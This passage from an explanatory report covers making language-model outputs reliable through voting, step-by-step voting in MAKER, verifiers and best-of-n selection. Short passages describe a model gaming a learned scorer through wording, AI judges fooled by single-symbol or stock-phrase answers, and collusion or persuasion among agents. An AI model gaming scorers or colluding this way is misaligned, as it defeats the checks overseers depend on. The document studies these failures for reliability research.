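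More samples and different prompts helped little. Going from 8 samples to 16 improved question answering by less than one point. Putting the question both before and after the documents added 2 to 3 points when the answer appeared early, but the gain shrank when the answer came later or the input was longer. Byerly and Khashabi propose weighting votes by where in the text each sample found its evidence, or having the model vote on short passages instead of the whole text. Another possibility is to shuffle the documents before each sample. The answer would then be near the beginning in some samples and in the middle in others, which would turn a systematic failure into one that varies from sample to sample.

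### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Developers also use agreement to decide how much to trust an answer. If 48 of 50 samples agree, their software may accept the answer. If the samples split, it may pass the question to a stronger model or a person. This method can fail when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, as it did on the eviction question.

Ding found that agreement was weakly related to correctness in the students' data. He ranked questions by the share of samples that gave the majority answer and compared this with whether the majority was right. The rank correlation, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

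High agreement among samples was the least reliable sign of a correct answer for the model whose samples agreed most often. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majorities were wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4.1-mini reached that level in 62% of results, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. In a separate group of runs that asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step, 28% were wrong. The Claude models showed a similar pattern. When agreement was at least 80%, Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time, though these figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions. Ding suspects that later stages of training concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but he did not test this.

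Zhang and colleagues examined why samples agree on a wrong answer. They took a set of 50 samples whose majority was wrong, then used other sets on the same question to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and which wrong answers it tended to give. They used these probabilities to simulate independent votes. If the simulated wrong majorities are as large as the real ones, the model's tendency to give certain wrong answers is enough to explain the agreement.

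For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models, which answered each test with one fixed prompt, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. The prompts rather than the models may explain the difference, since each set of GPT-4.1 samples came from a student with a different prompt. With model preferences that varied from set to set, the simulation more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME. Samples drawn from one prompt therefore look much like independent draws from a model whose most likely answer is wrong.

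Repeated samples can agree for reasons that have little to do with an answer's content, such as the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and had two models answer again. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D less often than the other options, whatever it contained. A developer can easily detect this kind of agreement by changing the order of the options between samples.

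Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of the shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general preferences among the options would alone have produced about five such matches. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which Ding considers likely for a minority of GPQA questions.

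Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the students' data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to an average of 19.8, with the same error rate. This works even when the consensus is wrong, because further samples would not have changed it. Passing low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 worked less well. The best version of this method got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered all of them.

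A developer who wants to know how consistently a model answers also has to decide how to divide the calls between questions and repeats. For two-answer questions, Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, derives an upper bound on the error of the estimate. With a budget of *B* calls, the bound is lowest for

$$\text{questions} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi B}{8}}, \qquad \text{repeats per question} = \sqrt{\frac{8B}{\pi}}$$

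With 1,000 calls, that means about 20 questions with 50 repeats each.

### Rewording prompts and weighting votes

If resampling one prompt keeps returning the same wrong answer, a developer can vary the prompt. Nowak lists this technique, called prompt ensembling, among the common ways to make models more reliable, but does not measure its benefit. Each student wrote their own prompt, so their data allows a rough estimate of what prompt ensembling could achieve. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong if at least 80% of a student's samples agreed and no more than 30% were correct. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, half of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one student, and 28% were confidently wrong for every student who ran them.

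On more than half of the questions where GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student, it was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question. This probably understates what rewording can do, since only two or three students ran each question on average, and a question that only one student ran automatically counts as wrong for everyone. The students may also have shared code, which would make their prompts more alike. However, a prompt that avoids confident error may still not produce a correct majority. The figures therefore suggest how often rewording could help, but they do not measure the accuracy of a vote across prompts.

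Weighting counts some of the existing samples more than others, so it can help only when at least one of them is correct. In one example, a model was asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It named Stephen King 47 times and the real author, Dean Koontz, 42 times. A plain vote would pick King, but giving the Koontz samples slightly more weight would reverse the result.

Weights can come from the model's own confidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 in which the model estimates the probability that each of its answers is true, and more confident answers count more in the vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method matched ordinary self-consistency with over 40% fewer samples on average. Confidence-weighted votes brought no consistent gain in *Consensus is Not Verification*, but there the models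 stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Ding compared both kinds of confidence with plain agreement on 50 GPQA questions and found that none of the three was clearly better at identifying correct answers.

Marina and colleagues instead trained a small program to rank the answers. It uses each answer's length, its number of votes relative to the leading answer, and how close it is in meaning to the others. It also uses whether any step of the reasoning strays from the rest, and whether samples that reach the same answer have similar intermediate steps. They tested it on up to 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, using two sets of factual questions and one of competition mathematics.

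With the same number of samples, the ranking program was on average 5% to 6% more accurate than a plain vote in relative terms. That is roughly two or three percentage points, since accuracy was around 35% on the factual questions and 60% in mathematics. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the program did better with 18 samples than the plain vote did with 99. It still often failed to pick a correct answer that was among the samples.

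The program also needs questions with known answers to learn from, and what it learns may not carry over to other subjects. When the researchers trained it on mathematics problems, its average accuracy on new ones was 59.8%. Its accuracy on the same new problems was 52.4% when they trained it on PopQA instead.

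## Voting at every step of a long task

A long task gives a model many chances to make a random error, and in some tasks a single error spoils everything that follows. If a task has *s* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run is *pˢ*. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. A million-step run has a 50% chance of being perfect only if the model errs about once in 1.4 million steps.

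Some critics of language models apply the same arithmetic to tokens and conclude that long texts are bound to go wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and decide whether the text holds together. If only 9 tokens in a 100-token text matter and each has a 1% error rate, the text comes out right 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token matters. They assembled this argument from other researchers' results and have not fitted it to a benchmark. It also offers little reassurance for tasks where every step builds on the last, such as updating an account balance after each transaction.

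Voting only on the final result of a long task wastes most of the work. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, so about one run in three is right. A user could run the whole calculation four times and take the most common result, picking at random if all four differ. The chance of a correct result is then 53%, even if no two wrong runs agree. The user could instead settle each step before starting the next, sampling it until one answer leads by three votes. That takes slightly less computing than the four full runs, and the calculation is right 98.6% of the time.

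The difference arises because a run that makes a mistake at step three contributes nothing to a vote on the final result, even if it got the other nine steps right. With a vote at each step, every sample of step four starts from the agreed result of step three.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computer engineers adopted this kind of correction in the 1950s. In triple modular redundancy, three identical circuits do the same calculation and a voting circuit passes on the majority result. SAPO, a Czechoslovak computer, was the first to use it. If each circuit works with probability *R* and the voter works with probability *R*ᵥ, the system works with probability

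$$R_v\,(3R^2 - 2R^3)$$

The expression in brackets is Condorcet's formula for three votes. Three circuits that each work 99% of the time, with a perfect voter, give a system that works 99.97% of the time. If the voter also works only 99% of the time, the system works 98.97% of the time, slightly less than one circuit alone. Engineers usually accept a single voter because a circuit that compares three signals is far simpler than the circuits that produce them. The launch computer of the Saturn rockets, however, had three voters, one for each copy of the next stage.

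The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) considered machines in which every part can fail, including the voters, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He presented the work in lectures in January 1952 and published it in 1956. He regarded error as "an essential part of the process", as important to a machine's design as its intended logic.

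If three signals are each wrong 10% of the time and the voter errs 1% of the time, the voter's output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Another vote among three such outputs brings the error rate down to 1.4%, and with further rounds it settles just above 1%, because the result can't be more reliable than the last voter. If the voters err more than one time in six, repeated rounds don't help, and the output's error rate drifts towards 50%.

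Von Neumann used multiplexing to avoid relying on a single final voter. Each signal travels along a bundle of lines, and the machine reads the value that most of them carry. At intervals, components he called restoring organs compare lines within the bundle and bring stray ones back to the majority value. Gács (1986) explains why this must happen throughout a computation. Information stored anywhere in an unreliable machine decays, so the machine has to keep renewing it. The method also needs fairly reliable parts. Warren McCulloch, who studied nerve networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

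### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI systems made up of agents, while working on schemes that combine many weak agents into a stronger one. If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of behaving badly, and any one of them can ruin the job, the group has a nearly 10% chance of failing. Repeating the construction would soon make failure almost certain. He therefore proposed a step called reliability amplification to bring the failure rate back down after each round.

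In the simplest form of voting at every step, three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each marks all the proposals it approves of. The system picks the proposal with the most approvals, or one of them if there is a tie. If each agent is independently bad 1% of the time, two or more are bad about 0.03% of the time. When just one is bad, the scheme works to the extent that the two good agents can recognize a good proposal.

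Christiano noted several reasons why this is harder than triplicating a circuit. A circuit has one correct output, but an agent may have many acceptable actions. If each copy of an agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers cannot agree on which to support, voting cannot get the failure rate below 1%. Once the group takes the first action of one agent's plan, the other two may not know how to continue it, so the agents need a shared plan that any of them could carry on. The scheme also depends on the agents having roughly equal ability, since a bad agent much cleverer than the others could persuade them to support its choice.

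A commenter on the proposal objected that if an agent is very likely to fail on some inputs, amplification makes it even more likely to fail on them. This follows from the jury theorem when each voter is right less than half the time. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### MAKER and the lead of *k* votes

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for solving the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that avoids most of these difficulties. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575. In tests earlier in 2025, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with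 five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The next call needs only these and the fixed instructions, so no agent has to pass on a plan.

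For each step, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. The same ratio holds however long the sequence is, and it therefore gives the odds that the correct answer wins. As a probability,

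$$\Pr(\text{correct answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If all steps are equally hard, the chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power *s*. The table gives the result for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy on one step | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 98% |
| 99% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
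| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each step can be sampled until one answer leads by *k* votes. At 99% accuracy, raising *k* from 3 to 4 makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed, and the average number of votes per step rises only from about 3.1 to 4.1. A vote of fixed size would need nine samples on every step for about the same reliability. Sampling until one answer leads by *k* needs fewer on average because it takes extra samples only on steps where the samples disagree.

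The lead required for an overall success rate *t* is

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} \right\rceil$$

which grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, each extra vote of lead allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of a perfect run. For a 95% chance, a million steps need a lead of 4 and a billion steps need 6. Weaker models need much longer votes. One that is right 60% of the time would need a lead of 42 for the 20-disk puzzle, or roughly 210 votes per step.

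Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the cost of having each call do several steps and voting on the whole batch. If each step is right with probability *p*, a batch of *m* steps is entirely right with probability *p* to the power *m*. Most of the wrong batches differ from one another, so matching answers become rarer as *m* grows, and the cost rises exponentially. At 99% accuracy per step, batches of 100 steps cost nearly three times as much as single steps, and batches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. The correct batch would still be the most common one, but finding it would take more calls than almost anyone could afford.

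### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a random sample of 10,000 steps. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. At its error rate, the winning answer at each step needed a lead of 3 votes to give the full run a 95% chance of having no errors. A higher-priced reasoning model would have cost more overall even if it never made an error and needed only one call per step.

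The researchers also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step failed in both runs, as would be expected if errors were independent. At about one error per thousand steps, each run would contain about ten errors, with only about a 1% chance of any overlap. If the errors had come from 20 error-prone steps that each failed half the time, about five would have failed in both runs. But the sample covered only 1% of the puzzle's million steps, so it could easily have missed a few dozen error-prone ones.

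MAKER also excludes suspicious replies from the vote, namely any that run past 750 tokens or break the required format. The researchers call this red-flagging. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one of these long replies, the model misread which disks it could move, found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the output limit.

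Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they contributed to shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, they would have found no more than one or two such steps. They found many more when they kept overlong replies and used a program that repaired bad formatting. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess. Code that repairs malformed answers may therefore add correlated errors to the vote.

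The full run made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so the long votes added almost nothing to the cost. A single perfect run is limited evidence of a 95% success rate, since a system with a 34% chance of success would also succeed in about one in three attempts. Luck is a less likely explanation, though, because the number of undecided steps fell steadily and because a weaker rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

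One step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that the researchers published, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one and made an illegal move. These replies contained the same move but different resulting positions. MAKER compares the move and the position together, so it counted them as different answers. A vote on the move alone would have counted them as the same answer, giving the correct answer a stronger rival. The researchers kept sampling after the vote was decided and confirmed that the correct answer's lead kept growing.

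### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Where *p* is below one half, the formula gives a lower chance of a correct answer as the required lead grows. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, voting picks the correct answer 23% of the time with a lead of 3, 16% with a lead of 4, and less than 2% with a lead of 10. Raising the lead to protect a million easy steps therefore makes a step like this more likely to fail, and one such failure is enough to ruin the run.

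In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In it, *n* red and *n* blue pieces face each other along a row with one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces a side, the solution takes 168 moves, far fewer than the 20-disk tower requires. The researchers supplied the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues had done, and called the model once per move.

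On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few with 12 or more pieces a side. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had similarly error-prone steps at 15 a side. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Method | Solved, 11 a side | Solved, 12 a side | Tokens per attempt, 12 a side |
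|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| Voting until one answer leads by 3 | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Voting helped a great deal at 11 pieces a side, where errors were still mostly random. At 12, the samples often produced the same wrong board, which then won the vote. The model usually chose the right piece to move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. On o4-mini's hardest steps, it tended to leave out one piece from a long row of reds, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue.

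Pushkin and Abbé present this as a possible limit of MAKER and doubt that red-flagging would catch errors a model makes confidently, but their voting baseline left red-flagging out. MAKER's format check rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check that counted the checkers would reject a board with a piece missing, which was the main error on those steps. It would also miss any wrong board with the right number of pieces, and nobody has tested whether the remaining replies would be mostly right. The researchers suggest numbering the pieces, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, which might keep the model from leaving one out.

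LEAD changes where the model starts. It first samples the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they differ, it has the model generate the next eight steps at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote among those replies on the disputed step. A model sometimes fails a step when it starts there but gets it right when it starts earlier. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when the call began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier, and every time when it began two or three steps earlier.

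Combining starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate at 13 pieces a side fell from 76% to zero. The result is also evidence against always making steps as small as possible, since a call that covers only one step cannot reveal that its answer leads to a dead end. However, LEAD runs the longer check only when samples disagree. With GPT-5.2 at 17 pieces a side, small groups of samples often agreed on a wrong answer, so the researchers raised the number of samples per step to 70. An attempt then used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step voting.

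### What step-by-step voting requires

In both puzzles, the researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish following a plan (execution) from finding one (insight), and their main experiment tests only execution. A short program could also solve the Towers of Hanoi instantly. The researchers chose the puzzle because the correct answer to every step is known, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. Someone using the method on insurance claims would have to check a sample of steps by hand to estimate the error rate, and that sample could miss rare hard steps.

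In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini also chose the steps. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, others solved the parts, and others voted on which split or solution to use. With enough votes, the system got all the products of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those of two six-digit numbers. This is closer to ordinary work, where planning is part of the job, but it again depends on an unreliable voter. A simple program compared the answers in the million-move run, whereas here a language model judged them, and it could prefer the same bad split every time.

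Even with a fixed plan, a program has to match the answers to each step, as in any vote. When answers don't match exactly, Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model decide which are equivalent, but the model could make mistakes in that comparison. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how groups of agents fail, finds that MAKER follows the same principle of small tasks and cross-checks that its theory recommends. It adds that the two are similar in structure only, because MAKER relies on repeated random draws, while the theory assumes deterministic logical checks.

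Meyerson and colleagues also argue that very small steps would make AI systems safer, because an agent that sees only one step has little opportunity to do harm, developers can audit it easily, and separate agents would find it hard to collude. This reasoning is sound for failures that require coordination or a view of the whole task. It is weaker for a bias that every copy of a model shares, since the copies can give the same bad answer without colluding. A harmful instruction in the overall strategy would also reach every step.

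Finally, the vote has to finish before the agent does anything irreversible. Hägele and colleagues noted the same limit for averaging. An agent that pays suppliers can vote on a proposed payment before sending it. But if each sample has to send a payment to find out whether the bank accepts it, taking three samples means sending three payments.

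## Choosing among samples with a verifier, and checking repeatedly

Unlike a vote, a verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. This works only if at least one sample is correct and the verifier chooses it over the wrong ones.

### Coverage and selection

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one sample is correct. If a model gets a task right 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including a correct one.

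Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old. On programming-competition problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage often followed a regular curve,

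$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{\,a k^{b}}$$

where *k* is the number of samples, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models and tests.

Coverage usually grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy would suggest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the samples that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced for 128 problems from the MATH dataset. On average, 27% of the samples were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, coverage would have been 96% with ten samples. It was actually 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

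High coverage is of little use if nobody can tell which sample is correct. MATH problems come without a checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

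*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong scoring model can find rare correct answers. The scoring model that Brown and colleagues used rarely did, though the correct samples may have contained enough sound reasoning for it to recognize them. When the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems, they found more than 90% of them sound. Most were sound even on problems that the model that generated the answers seldom got right.

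The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is also a coverage figure, because the benchmark's own tests both picked the successful repair and graded it. Engineers seldom have a complete set of tests for a bug fix in advance.

### Proof checkers and formal statements

Selection is easiest in formal mathematics, where a program can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid. A user can therefore keep drawing samples until one passes, and any increase in coverage means more problems solved.

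However, the checker establishes only that the proof fits the formal statement, which may not match what the user meant. Suppose a user wants a proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the checker will accept a thousand valid proofs without revealing the omission. More sampling can make the problem worse, since a proof that uses the loophole may be much easier to find than the intended one.

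Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into Lean so that more tasks can have a sound checker. The risk is then that the translation is wrong. Several separate translations might expose a mistake if they disagree, but not if they all misread the problem in the same way.

Unit tests are weaker than proof checkers because they try only some of a program's possible inputs. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues looked at 122 competition problems with known Python solutions and found 35 on which a supposedly correct solution failed the tests. Some of those problems allowed several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

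### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a model is right on 20% of its samples for a task, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts all 200 correct answers and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 200 times out of 240, or 83% of the time. With 10,000 samples, it accepts 2,000 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, which is still 83%.

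In general, let *p* be the share of samples that are correct, τ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The ceiling on accuracy is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Iyengar also gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after *n* samples. If *s* is the bottom line of that fraction, the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample, then

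$$\Pr(\text{correct after } n) = \text{ceiling} \times \bigl[1-(1-s)^n\bigr]$$

In the example, this is 62% after five samples, 78% after ten and 83% after twenty. Coverage after twenty samples is 99%, so false positives lower the result by about 16 percentage points, and further sampling cannot recover that loss.

A second check can raise the ceiling, but how much depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it passes 5% of all wrong answers and its errors are independent of the first check's, it passes only 2 of the 40 false positives, and 99% of accepted answers are right. A check with the same overall error rate could instead pass 60% of those false positives. That would leave 24, and 89% of accepted answers would be right.

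Rejecting correct answers does no lasting harm if the verifier never accepts a wrong one, because the user can draw more samples. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, rejecting correct ones lowers the highest accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. If the verifier in the example also rejected half the correct answers, accepted answers would be right only 71% of the time. Such rejections do the most harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar reports that an AI verifier for software repairs reduced the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

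### Why further attempts bring more false positives

The ceiling depends on how often the model gets the task right. If only 1% of samples are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right just 17% of the time. Easy tasks tend to get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is much less likely to be right.

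The table shows the effect on a set of tasks. The model is right 50% of the time on half of them and 1% of the time on the rest. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The last column assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Right minus wrong |
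|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 11.3% | 41.7% | 35.7 |
| 20 | 53.6% | 31.8% | 14.7% | 21.8 |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 12.0 |

The number of right answers never falls, but wrong answers accumulate faster after the fourth attempt. After twenty attempts, the user is no better off than after one, even if the computing is free.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first measured this effect systematically. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises with only a few tests per exercise, and those tests served as the verifier. They drew at least 200 samples from each model per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the same sets with many more tests. In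 one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also removed the decimal part of each number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling with those tests could bring them level with GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written, breaking more of the naming and layout rules in the prompt.

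The researchers then scored each right answer as 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one, and counted unanswered tasks as 0. Once wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning that the user would do better not to use the model. For some models, including Code Llama, false positives increased slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference between models.

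These results depend heavily on the quality of the tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and tasks like these account for most of the effect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers of attempts are a poor guide to current models, but the ceiling applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

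*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) later found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. It sorted problems by how many samples a model needed before one passed the verifier, then had human experts recheck the accepted answers. The more samples a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. AI judges that rechecked the answers underestimated the error rate.

Iyengar reports that on HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of models, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that are accepted, while they measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and so pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its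 wrong answers pass, its ceiling is 88%. If a strong one is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, its ceiling is 95%. Because the verifier's error rate varies with the model, a developer who changes the model has to measure it again.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n keeps the sample with the highest score, so the selection becomes stricter as *n* grows. With ten samples, the winner typically comes from the top tenth of the model's output by score, and with a thousand, from the top thousandth. If the scorer makes its worst mistakes on the highest-scoring outputs, best-of-n will eventually select one of those mistakes as *n* grows.

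Suppose 30% of a model's samples are correct and the scorer gives them 8 out of 10. Another 69% are wrong and get 5, while the remaining 1% are wrong but written in a style that the scorer rates 10. Best-of-n then succeeds if at least one sample is correct and none has the misleading style, which happens with probability

$$0.99^n - 0.69^n$$

Accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline. Researchers call this over-optimization. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and others of how optimizing against a learned score can make true performance worse.

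An ensemble of scorers helps if its members make different mistakes. If the first scorer gives the misleading answers 10 and a second gives them 5, their average drops to 7.5 and the correct answers rank first again. If the second scorer also overrates the style, the average stays at 10 and the misleading answers still rank first. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of scoring models reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some of their errors.

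AI judges can have crude weaknesses of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably safer. This weakness matters little to a user who draws twenty samples, because a model asked a mathematics question will rarely reply with a single symbol. It is more dangerous in training, which rewards a model for whatever scores well. The same review describes a model trained against a scorer that rated each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of its gain in score disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

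The rule for choosing also matters. In the example, a user could pick at random among the samples that score at least 8. The chosen answer would be right 97% of the time, and drawing more samples would not lower that figure. Iyengar proves that, in general, accepting everything above a threshold gives the average accuracy of all accepted answers, while taking the maximum tends towards the accuracy of answers at the very top of the scale. Which is better depends on the scorer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, taking the highest score from one combination of verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that AI judges had accepted. On the science questions of GPQA, taking the highest score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for choosing among answers that passed a single judge call.

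Other researchers have proposed rules that rely less on the top score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) concludes that best-of-n can stop improving with more samples when the model has limited coverage of good answers, and that a form of rejection sampling reduces the problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) deals with verifiers that guide a model while it is still writing. Small errors in such a verifier can build up over a long answer, so the method occasionally erases some of the text and lets the model continue from an earlier point. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) ranks up to 128 samples without a verifier, using statistics from the samples themselves, and reports results that rival those of consensus methods.

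No single rule was best in all of Iyengar's comparisons. Always using the strongest model, always checking as much as possible and always using the same threshold each lost at least 2.5 percentage points in at least one comparison. Iyengar's own method requires a small set of tasks with known answers. It measures the model and verifier on those tasks, then uses the results to divide the computing between samples and checks. On new tasks, it came within about 0.8 points of the best division chosen in hindsight.

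### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested how well mediocre verifiers work in combination. They drew 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and had up to 33 open scoring models and AI judges rate each sample. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with different ways of choosing an answer. Weaver is the researchers' own method.

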